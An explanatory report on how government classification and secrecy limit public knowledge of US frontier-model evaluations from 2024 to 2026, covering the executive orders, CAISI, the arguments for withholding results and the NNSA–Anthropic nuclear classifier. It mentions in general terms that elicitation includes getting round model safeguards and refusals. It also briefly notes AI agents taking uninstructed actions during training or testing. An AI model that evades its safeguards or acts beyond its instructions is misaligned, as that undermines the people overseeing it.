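# Classification and Secrecy as Limits on Public Knowledge of Frontier AI Risk

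## What a model evaluation contains and the ways it can be withheld

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models, and some governments, run structured tests called evaluations to look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Much of what outsiders know about a particular model's dangers comes from evaluation results that somebody chose to publish. In the United States, government testing has become partly secret since June 2026, when Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities.

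Classified information is information that a government has formally marked secret because its release could damage national security. Much other information is unclassified but still withheld, as when a company files a result away or an agency never posts a report. People often confuse the two, which causes trouble because the person who can release a classified result is usually not the person who can release an unposted one, and the legal grounds for requesting them differ.

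### Seven parts of an evaluation

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, set out its methods in UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. In one format that it uses extensively, testers give a model a set of software tools and ask it to find a "flag", a piece of text that they have hidden in a target computer system. A program then checks whether the model found it. Even a test this simple produces seven things that an agency or company can publish or keep secret:

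1. The test tasks, meaning the problems the model has to solve. Testers have a reason to hide these that has nothing to do with national security, since a developer could train a model on published tasks and spoil the score.
2. The elicitation method, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to draw out the model's full ability.
3. The score.
4. The threshold, the result at which an agency or company treats the model as dangerous enough to trigger some action.
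5. The decision, such as releasing the model, delaying it or restricting who can use it.
6. Who took part: the agency, the developer, any outside contractor.
7. The fact that a test took place.

An agency can withhold almost any combination of an evaluation's parts. It could publish the scores but keep the tasks secret, or announce only its decision. The main constraint is that hiding the existence of a test also hides its score. Testers can set the threshold before they test anything, so an agency could publish it without revealing anything about any particular model.

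### What a reader loses when each part goes missing

In a hypothetical evaluation, an agency asks a model to break into a simulated company network in ten separate runs, and the model succeeds in six. The agency's rule is that a model counts as dangerous if it succeeds in at least seven of the ten, so the agency announces that the model "passed".

Ten runs is not many. If the model's true success rate is $p$, the usual exact method finds the lowest and highest values of $p$ that are reasonably compatible with six successes, by solving

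$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{10-k}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{10}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{10-k}=0.025$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%, so the test is compatible with a model that breaks in on about a quarter of its attempts and with one that breaks in on nearly nine in ten.

A reader told only that the model "passed" learns none of this, not even whether the model succeeded at the attack or stayed under the danger line. A model that failed all ten runs would also have "passed", and its interval would run from 0% to about 31%, well below the line. It is much less clear that the model with six successes is below the line, because a model whose true rate was exactly 70% would score six or fewer, and so pass, in about 35% of ten-run tests.

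Now suppose the agency publishes the six out of ten but keeps the threshold to itself. The reader can work out the interval but has nothing to compare it with. If the line sits at nine out of ten, the whole interval falls below it and the announcement looks sound. If the line sits at seven, a good part of the interval falls above it. Nor can the reader check that the agency chose the line before it saw the score. If next year's model scores eight and also passes, the line may have been nine all along, or the agency may have moved it. (UK AISI's stated goal is to define in advance which results count as above a threshold, which guards against this only if somebody outside can see the definition.)

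Withholding the elicitation method does subtler damage, because the reader has the score and the threshold and the comparison looks complete. But the interval covers only chance variation between repeated runs of one set-up. UK AISI lists several ways to get more out of a model: better prompts, different settings, extra training on similar tasks, getting round the safeguards that make it refuse, and "scaffolding", the software that gives it tools or queries it repeatedly. A second team that did more of this might see nine successes out of ten from the same model. Running the original set-up a hundred times would not fix the problem, since sixty successes would only narrow the interval to roughly 50% to 70% around a number that might be too low. UK AISI acknowledges that it has a long way to go before it could claim to reach the ceiling that a well-motivated attacker would. Scores can also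 be too high if testers tune their methods on the same tasks that they later score, which is why the institute keeps the two sets apart. A reader who does not know the method cannot tell whether to worry that the score is too low or too high.

### Formal classification

Classification in the United States rests almost entirely on presidential orders. Lauren Harper criticised this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026). The order in force is Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information*, which President Obama signed in 2009 and a later president can rewrite without Congress. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) at the National Archives, which supervises the system, still cited the order as its authority in a 2026 notice.

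Under the order an official can classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has "original classification authority", which belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads whom the President designates, and officials to whom they delegate it in writing.
- The government owns, produced or controls the information, or somebody produced it for the government.
- The information falls into a listed category. The ones that fit AI testing best are scientific or technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and weapons of mass destruction.
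- The official determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

Information is Confidential if its disclosure is expected to cause "damage", Secret if it is expected to cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage".

The condition about government control matters a lot for AI. If an agency ran the invented test above, it could try to classify the score. If the developer ran the same test on its own computers, for its own purposes, and got the same score, officials could not use the order to classify it unless it came under government control.

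Most classification is derivative, meaning that it copies an earlier decision into a new document. An agency writes a classification guide listing the elements of a subject that must stay secret, and anyone who later writes a document containing one of those elements carries the marking forward, without needing classification authority of their own. Harper of the Knight First Amendment Institute cites figures showing that agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in fiscal year 2017, the last year for which government-wide counts exist. One line about thresholds in a guide could therefore determine whether every later test report is classified.

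The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide a violation of law or an administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. If they have significant doubt about whether to classify something, they are supposed to leave it unclassified, though outsiders have no right to enforce this rule in court. Where the secret part of a document is small, its writers should put that part in a classified addendum whenever practicable. Under these rules, an agency could already publish an evaluation's score and keep the tasks in an addendum. Officials apply the rules more loosely in practice. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that an August 2026 Air Force notice described hundreds of officials with original classification authority, high error rates and frequent overclassification.

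Several provisions bear directly on the seven parts. An official can classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something new, so a table of unclassified scores could become secret as a table. Releasing information that a foreign government supplied in confidence is presumed to do damage, and this presumption would cover confidential results from a partner such as UK AISI. An agency can refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists when the fact of its existence is classified. It can also classify a record after someone has requested it, if it has never officially released the record and its head or another senior official takes part in or directs the decision for each document. Classification lasts ten years by default, far longer than any model stays at the frontier, and can be extended to 25.

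The originating agency can declassify information, as can the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence matters. The President can declassify anything an executive agency produced (Congressional Research Service, *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest*, 2025). The President may also try to delegate that power. President Trump said that his appointee Bill Pulte could declassify "whatever" he wants, and a former official warned that this could expose cyber exploits (DiMolfetta, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*, 2026). Congress can pass a law directing a review. The two intelligence committees can also vote to disclose information, after which the President has five days to object and the full chamber can take up the question. A citizen can ask the originating agency for a "mandatory declassification review" and, if refused, appeal within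 the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials from several departments. An agency head who loses there can appeal to the President, and the information stays classified during that appeal.

### Clearance and need to know

The government can still share classified information with people it has approved. Under the White House order, a person needs a clearance (a favorable ruling on eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a "need to know", which means that someone in the executive branch has determined that the person requires the specific information for a lawful and authorized governmental function. An academic with a clearance who wants to check an agency's statistics would not normally meet the need-to-know condition through curiosity or expertise alone. The agency could bring the academic in as a consultant, and it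 can waive the condition for historical researchers and some former officials. In an emergency that threatens life, an agency head can disclose classified information to people without clearances.

### Restricted Data

Nuclear weapons information follows separate rules. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, even if no official has reviewed it. The ordinary classification order does not cover Restricted Data, so the Energy Department decides on release under the Act's procedures, which Congress can change. A test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon might produce Restricted Data even in a private laboratory. There is no equivalent rule for AI in general. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Act as a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research, but they expect courts to see such a scheme as a prior restraint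 on speech, which is presumptively unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

### Controlled unclassified information

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is a category between classified and public information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* defines the program as covering information that requires protection under a law, regulation or government-wide policy but is neither classified nor covered by the Atomic Energy Act. The program has its own executive order, 13556, which ISOO (2026) was still applying in September. The National Archives lists more than 100 types of CUI, from technical military data to tax records. Agencies apply the marking unevenly. According to Federal News Network's *CMMC review* (2026), the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy complained that the Defense Department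 had sometimes treated publicly available information as CUI.

The agency that applied a controlled unclassified information (CUI) marking can lift it. The September 2026 guidance also tells agencies to set a specific date or event for lifting controls and to run a process for challenges, according to Mondaq's *New ISOO Guidance Directs Federal Agencies To Provide More CUI Guidance* (2026). A CUI marking alone is not a legal ground for refusing a public records request.

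### Trade secrets, nondisclosure agreements and plain silence

A trade secret is business information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes steps to protect. A developer might claim trade-secret protection for its elicitation methods or internal scores. No official has to approve the claim, and a court usually examines it only if someone sues. Officials may not classify information to restrain competition, so trade-secret law is the proper way to address a developer's purely commercial concerns.

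Outside testers often sign a nondisclosure agreement to get access to a company's model. The company can release them from the agreement at any time, but disclosure against its wishes takes a court order, a legislative subpoena or a law that requires publication. The Western Journal's *Trump Signs Modified AI Executive Order Behind Closed Doors* (2026) reproduces wording from Executive Order 14409 that also makes developers' early sharing of models with the government subject to nondisclosure requirements.

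The simplest way to withhold an evaluation is not to publish it. A finished report can go unpublished even when no marking or contract restricts its release, because nobody had a duty to post it or because a manager preferred not to. The agency's leadership can quickly release it, Congress can require publication, and the public can request the record.

### The records law and its exemptions

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies and sue if an agency refuses. Agencies may hold back material that falls under listed exemptions, four of which matter most for AI testing:

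- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, so a requester can argue in court that the classification did not meet the order's own standards.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret. The Atomic Energy Act is one such statute, and another protects the activities of the National Security Agency even where nobody has classified them.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from someone outside government, such as a developer.
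- Exemption 5 covers internal deliberation, including the drafts and advice that officials exchange before they decide something, which could take in a memo arguing over where to put a threshold.

FOIA covers only federal agency records. If a developer tests its own model and never gives the government the result, there is no federal record to request.

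## How US testing of frontier models moved out of public view, 2024 to 2026

The US government began building its own records on frontier models in 2024 through the US AI Safety Institute, a new part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That August, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, signed agreements to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

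At first, the US AI Safety Institute published its results. In November 2024 it and its British counterpart, UK AISI, released a joint report on tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed in December by one on OpenAI's o1. The testers had worked on both models before release, but the reports came out afterwards, too late for anyone to use them to argue for a delay. Outside researchers could still read what the testers had tried and disagree with it.

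Also in November 2024, the Commerce Department announced the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The institute chaired it, and its members came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. Some of these agencies hold classified knowledge about weapons and cyber operations, and a serious test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon would be hard to write without it. Some secret testing therefore probably took place well before the 2026 order, though a civilian unit was in charge at this stage.

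In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It continued to test models before release and publish information about their capabilities, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.

In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allowed testing in classified environments. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that CAISI had already run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers were supplying versions with weaker safeguards, which makes elicitation easier.

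A classified environment lets testers with clearances use secret tasks or check a model's answers against secret knowledge. The tasks and knowledge stay secret, but whether to classify the score is a separate decision, so CAISI could in principle run a test on a classified network and publish an unclassified summary. For the unreleased models among the 40, commercial confidentiality is a more likely reason for silence than classification, since a published score would reveal something about a product that its maker had not yet announced.

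### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The version he signed reflects that concern, since all of its provisions for developers are voluntary.

The testing provisions are in section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register. The lead agencies are the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. They had 60 days, until August 1. The order lists the Commerce Department only among those to consult, through NIST's director, and CAISI does not appear in it.

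Clause (a) directs the agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The benchmarking process is clearly classified, but the clause is ambiguous about the threshold. If that process determines the threshold, the threshold is the output of a classified process, but if the agencies determine it separately, the clause does not specify whether it is classified. The ordinary rules on classification apply under either reading.

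The classified process covers only cyber abilities, so an agency that wants to keep secret a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen needs some other ground. Theo Bearman, one of several researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, who commented on the order in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, wanted designation to take account of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, and of a model's ability to do AI research on its own. That would give officials a fuller view of the risks, but it would also put more results out of public sight if the agencies did it by widening the benchmark and kept all of it classified.

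The rest of clause (a) gives the "determination" to the Director of the NSA, who consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the Director of CISA and officials from the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War). The list omits the Commerce Department. This wording is also ambiguous. Grammatically, the Director determines the threshold, but in Rosen and O'Brien's summary the Director decides which models cross it. If both are right, the same official sets the threshold and then applies it, and no outsider can check that the threshold was set first. The choice of the NSA also matters for anyone requesting records, because a special statute shields the agency's activities from disclosure.

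The agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not define "researchers", set criteria for what is appropriate or give a deadline. Sharing a classified assessment with a cleared researcher would not make it public. Officials could read the phrase as permission to write unclassified summaries for university scientists, or they could share nothing beyond the developer's own result. Brianna Rosen, the institute's director of research for frontier security, noted that the order leaves open which factors decide coverage and how much of this the public will see.

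Clause (b) sets up the voluntary testing framework, which has three elements:

- Developers can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation. A company could therefore have a model designated and then never release it, and the public might not learn that the model existed.
- Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
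- Developers and the government choose together which trusted partners get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

The order's 30-day window comes before a model's release to trusted partners, though people often describe it as coming before public release, which may be later. Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply. Bearman pointed out that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions because companies gave them too little time. With less time, testers can do fewer runs and less elicitation, so readers who do not know how long the testers had cannot tell how much weight to give a reassuring result.

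The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These seem meant to bind the government, to protect the developer's valuable model from thieves and competitors, but the wording would also allow terms that stop a developer from talking about the government's tests. The conditions can keep an unclassified score out of public view as effectively as classification would.

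Under clause (c), section 3 does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Licensing would probably have produced written decisions that refused applicants could contest and reporters could request, whereas a voluntary review need not produce any public document.

The clause limits only section 3, and officials have other powers over AI models, such as export controls, which let the government restrict who gets access to a technology across borders. In its July brief, the Congressional Research Service mentioned that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggested that Congress look at how such actions affect companies' compliance and later policy. The brief omits the model's name, the legal power officials used and the finding that prompted them to act. The government therefore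 forced the suspension of access to at least one model in the same period that it set up a voluntary process, and its reasons for doing so are harder to find than the text of the voluntary process.

Section 3 does not require anyone to report to Congress, publish the threshold or any result even in summary, or review the arrangement after some period. It gives developers no way to appeal an NSA designation they think is wrong, and under section 5(c) the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Developers can decline to take part, which is a rough substitute for an appeal, but the public has nothing comparable. Bearman also found no apparent role for independent evaluators in the benchmarking process. The order does not forbid the agencies to publish, however, so they could release the framework, a list of covered models or a yearly summary of results at any time after declassifying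 any secret parts.

### CAISI stops publishing its model reports

Within about a week of the signing, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times. The sources said that the officials included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose White House office coordinates cyber policy, and that the White House had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. News coverage had already made those agreements public.

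None of this involved classification, so outsiders had no marking to challenge. CAISI kept evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Anyone can still file a FOIA request for the reports it finished in that time, though the agency might withhold a developer's trade secrets.

The evidence for the halt is fairly good. Members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped, and the Associated Press reported in November that the center was no longer publishing its research. The evidence about who gave the order, and why, is weaker. When the Journal asked, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston praised Cairncross and called the president's AI agenda a government-wide effort, but she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

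Some of the Journal's sources attributed the halt to growing concern about national security after Anthropic's Mythos, a model capable of carrying out cyberattacks. Others described a dispute over authority, in which some officials were upset that Cairncross was gaining influence and thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing. In April the White House had asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign only days after he started, and some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. These explanations are compatible, and the public record does not show which mattered most. It is not clear that industry wanted the halt, since OpenAI had just called for CAISI to get more resources and responsibilities.

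Cairncross may already have been helping to manage CAISI when he told it to stop publishing in June. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an article in The Information, a technology news site, in which a senior Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to co-manage the center six months earlier, around April. If the official was right, the instruction was closer to an ordinary decision by a boss than to the White House reaching into an independent agency, though it was still a decision to withhold unclassified work.

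The halt was supposed to last while officials implemented the order. The order's 60-day period ended on August 1 and the administration said it had finished the framework, but CAISI did not resume its model reports. If implementation continues for as long as the benchmark is in use, the halt could last indefinitely.

### An unclassified framework that the public cannot read

On August 3, 2026, a White House official confirmed that the testing framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The same day, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quoted an unnamed official who, when asked about the secrecy, said that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The answer strongly suggests that the framework is unclassified and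 that the government is choosing to withhold it.

A day later, three unnamed sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). On the day of the industry briefing, the White House would not comment on whether it planned a release, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

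Accounts differ on what the companies had seen by then. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's sources said those three and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. Both could be true if the draft lacked detail or the final version differed from it. Companies that were not invited knew even less, and Semafor noted that they could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in to a framework they had not read.

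The companies at the August 4 meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Fortune reported that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models the framework includes, where the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) added that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a partner.

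*Scoop* also contained one of the few details to emerge about how the reviews work. According to people familiar with the discussions, officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. There is a reasonable case for this, because testing an early version may reveal little about the product people end up using. But a problem found just before launch costs more to fix, and the company is under more pressure to release anyway. The order refers to models "under development", which would have allowed earlier testing.

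The order's wording is ambiguous about whether the threshold is classified, and no published document settles the question. Axios and Constantin both reported that it is, and Axios added that officials would share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate". They may well be right, since an official could have classified it under the ordinary rules without announcing it.

By September 10 the White House had not released the framework or indicated when it might. CBS News reported that neither the administration nor the companies had to disclose the results of a review, or even whether they had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The public therefore learned of the review from the company under review, but did not learn the score, the threshold, how long the review took or whether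 OpenAI changed anything as a result. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, wrote to the White House urging it to release the framework, and *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit over the secrecy.

The table applies the seven parts of an evaluation to a review under the order, as things stood that autumn.

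| Part | Status | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test tasks | Classified | The order's text |
| Elicitation method | Probably classified, as part of the benchmarking process | Inference from the order's text |
| Score | Probably classified; agencies may share it "as appropriate" | Inference from the order's text |
| Threshold | Reportedly classified | Axios and Constantin; the order's text is ambiguous |
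| Decision to designate a model | Unpublished; unclear whether classified | Fortune |
| Who took part | Unpublished unless a company volunteers it | CBS News |
| Fact that a test took place | Unpublished unless a company volunteers it | CBS News |

The framework document is unclassified, so the White House could post it without a formal declassification decision, perhaps after removing companies' confidential information. Releasing the benchmark's tasks would require such a decision, most likely by the NSA.

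### The renamed center and the White House

On September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications and in documents not fixed by statute (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The same day six companies signed a one-page voluntary accord promising internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. Clayton can declassify intelligence information, so he may be able to release some of the secret test results.

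The center itself probably came under closer White House control. In October an unnamed White House official told The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross, because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. In November two unnamed former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The accounts from serving and former officials both point to a shift in control, but its exact form is less certain, since one describes a planned transfer of three people and the other an informal request to report.

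AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* also described how weak the center had become. The White House removed its director in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST had also served as acting director since then. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Critics told AP that officials close to the president might alter or mute findings to suit the tech industry. Others argued that the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISI.

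With so little money, no permanent leader and a run of departures, the center might have published less even if nobody had told it to stop. But it still worked with the NSA and CISA to develop ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents take uninstructed actions during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST said the practices drew partly on the center's experience running secure tests of frontier models. So the center kept giving public advice based partly on its tests without publishing the tests, which fits an instruction aimed at model assessments better than it fits a lack of staff.

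The administration's public attention turned to the companies' own controls. On December 3 its AI task force met the accord's signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which summarises the White House statement, reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have an independent board committee meet by January 31, 2027. None of these milestones involves publishing an audit, and the summary contains nothing about releasing the testing framework.

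The White House did publish one finding about risk that day. According to its statement, officials and companies "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies related to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data secure, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." CNA's summary gives no evidence for the assessment and does not name the agency that made it. The word "widespread" also leaves open whether particular systems are at risk.

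## The case for keeping tests, thresholds and results secret

The Trump administration has said little in public about why it keeps AI testing secret. Its most detailed explanation came in a FOIA lawsuit in which the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sought the testing framework and related records. On October 30, 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) replied for four defendants that all 30 records it had found were exempt, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). ONCD wrote that unauthorized disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security." It also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of internal advice.

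The 30 records include the seven-page framework. ONCD cited Exemption 1, among other grounds, for withholding it. That exemption covers only classified information, but a White House official had suggested in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since then, or classified only part of it and relied on other exemptions for the rest.

The phrase "grave damage" does not explain how the damage would happen. In August, Fortune (2026) found it unclear whether the secrecy was meant to protect national security or to avoid input from outside researchers. Security writers, members of Congress and AI companies have given more specific arguments, most of which fall under five claims. The table shows which of the seven parts of an evaluation each claim would justify withholding.

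| Argument | Parts it supports withholding | Parts it does not reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A test can teach the harmful skill | Tasks, elicitation method, detailed breakdowns of the score | Overall score, threshold, decision, who took part, fact of the test |
| A published threshold helps adversaries | Threshold, and either scores or decisions, which together reveal it | Tasks, elicitation method, who took part, fact of the test |
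| Some tests need secret knowledge | Tasks, some elicitation methods, some scores | Threshold in general terms, decision, who took part, fact of the test |
| Published tasks stop measuring anything | Tasks, while they are in use | Everything else |
| Developers share models only in confidence | Before release, anything about the model; after release, ways round its safeguards | Threshold; after release, most of the rest |

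### A test can teach the harmful skill

To test whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, testers need questions that follow the real steps and a marking guide that separates right answers from wrong ones. Anyone who obtained both would have an outline of the process with the common mistakes already corrected. Publishing a cybersecurity task built around a zero-day (a software flaw its maker does not yet know about) would reveal the flaw to every reader. The elicitation method can be just as useful to an attacker, since it may include prompts that get round a model's refusals and might also work on models already on sale.

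People seem to be trying to misuse these models. CBS News reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. Even *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a sharp critique in Homeland Security News Wire, accepts that evaluations should not share information that could help someone carry out an AI-powered cyberattack.

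Sometimes a result on its own is dangerous too. Mark and Scher quote a history of nuclear secrecy about physicists who chose to withhold papers in 1940, before any government required it. One paper reported how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, and the value indicated that graphite would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down in a reactor. German scientists made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Publishing the value might have corrected their mistake.

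The graphite example carries over only partly to AI. The graphite figure was a fact about nature that anyone with a laboratory could use, whereas a model's score applies only to that model, and somebody who can use the model can find out a lot by trying it. An attacker therefore learns very little from an overall score like "six out of ten". A breakdown by step is more useful, because it could show which model to trust with the hardest step and which answers to ignore. How much attackers have actually gained from published details is an empirical question, and cybersecurity has the longest record on it.

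### A published threshold gives adversaries a line to aim for or stay under

The closest published argument comes from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, which suggested that the US government may want "strategic ambiguity" about frontier capabilities, at least temporarily, to give policymakers time to respond. CSET was writing about capabilities, but its reasoning also applies to thresholds. A cyber threshold roughly indicates how good at hacking a model must be before American officials worry. A rival government could treat it as an estimate of what American networks can withstand and as a goal for its own models.

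Developers might want to keep a model just under the threshold, because designation brings confidentiality terms and possibly a delay.

The trouble is that secrecy does little to stop this. In the hypothetical ten-run test from earlier, the agency treats seven successes as dangerous, and a model whose true success rate is exactly 70% still passes about 35% of the time. If its developer can submit three versions of equal ability and release whichever one passes, the chance that at least one gets through is

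$$1-(1-0.35)^3 \approx 0.73$$

This works even if the developer does not know the threshold, because it only needs a yes or no each time, which Executive Order 14409 lets it request. The agency would do better to limit repeat submissions or to pool the runs from all three versions. Axios reported that officials may also share the threshold with developers, so the companies with the most direct reason to stay under it may learn what it is while the public does not.

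An agency that wants to keep a threshold secret also has to hide either its scores or its decisions. If it announces that it left alone a model that scored six and designated one that scored eight, readers know that the threshold is seven or eight. After a few more models, they would know it exactly.

This looks like the weakest of the five arguments, at least for numerical thresholds. A threshold of "seven out of ten" on tasks that nobody outside has seen gives a foreign laboratory almost nothing to aim for. A threshold described in words, such as "can break into a company network without human help", gives it slightly more, but any competent rival could probably have guessed that threshold.

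### Some tests need knowledge that is already secret

Only someone who knows how nuclear weapons work can check whether a model's advice on them is correct, and most such people are in government. CSET reported that CAISI and the Energy Department's national laboratories were working on evaluations that use classified datasets to assess chemical and biological risks. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who wants mandatory NSA reviews of powerful models, argued in November 2026 that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

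The argument for secrecy is very strong for the tasks and their answers, because a laboratory cannot publish a question whose answer is Restricted Data. It is weaker for scores. The best reason to withhold a score is that a high one confirms that the model's answers are right, which would give someone who had already got an answer from the public version, and doubted it, a reason to believe it. A low score doesn't confirm this, but if an agency publishes only low scores, readers can infer that the unpublished ones are high.

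### The nuclear tests of Claude

The best-documented example of cleared testing is the work with Anthropic by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear stockpile. In April 2024, NNSA experts began "red-teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to make it misbehave, in this case by giving out information that could help someone build a weapon. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. A presidential memorandum called for this kind of classified testing in October 2024, so the practice predates Executive Order 14409 by well over a year.

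Anthropic withheld the findings because they were sensitive, but it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that those groups could run their own tests.

After about a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic started to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. According to Anthropic's August 2025 announcement, the NNSA drew up a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to use it, and Anthropic turned the list into the classifier.

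When they came to test the classifier, the NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. So Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 artificial prompts. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, the NNSA checked the labels, and they repeated the cycle to improve the classifier.

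Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

An outsider can do quite a lot with those three numbers. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a missed concerning prompt. Errors were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones, so about 73% of the test set (0.038 divided by 0.052) must have been concerning. If the figures cover a set of roughly 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless. To find the highest false-alarm rate $f$ that is reasonably compatible with no false alarms in 80 tries, solve

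$$(1-f)^{80}=0.05$$

which gives a little under 4%. That could matter in practice, because real users have far more harmless conversations about nuclear topics than dangerous ones. In 100,000 harmless conversations, a 4% rate would produce 4,000 false flags. It is also unclear from Anthropic's account whether the final figures came from fresh prompts or from prompts that had already guided the improvements, which would make them too flattering.

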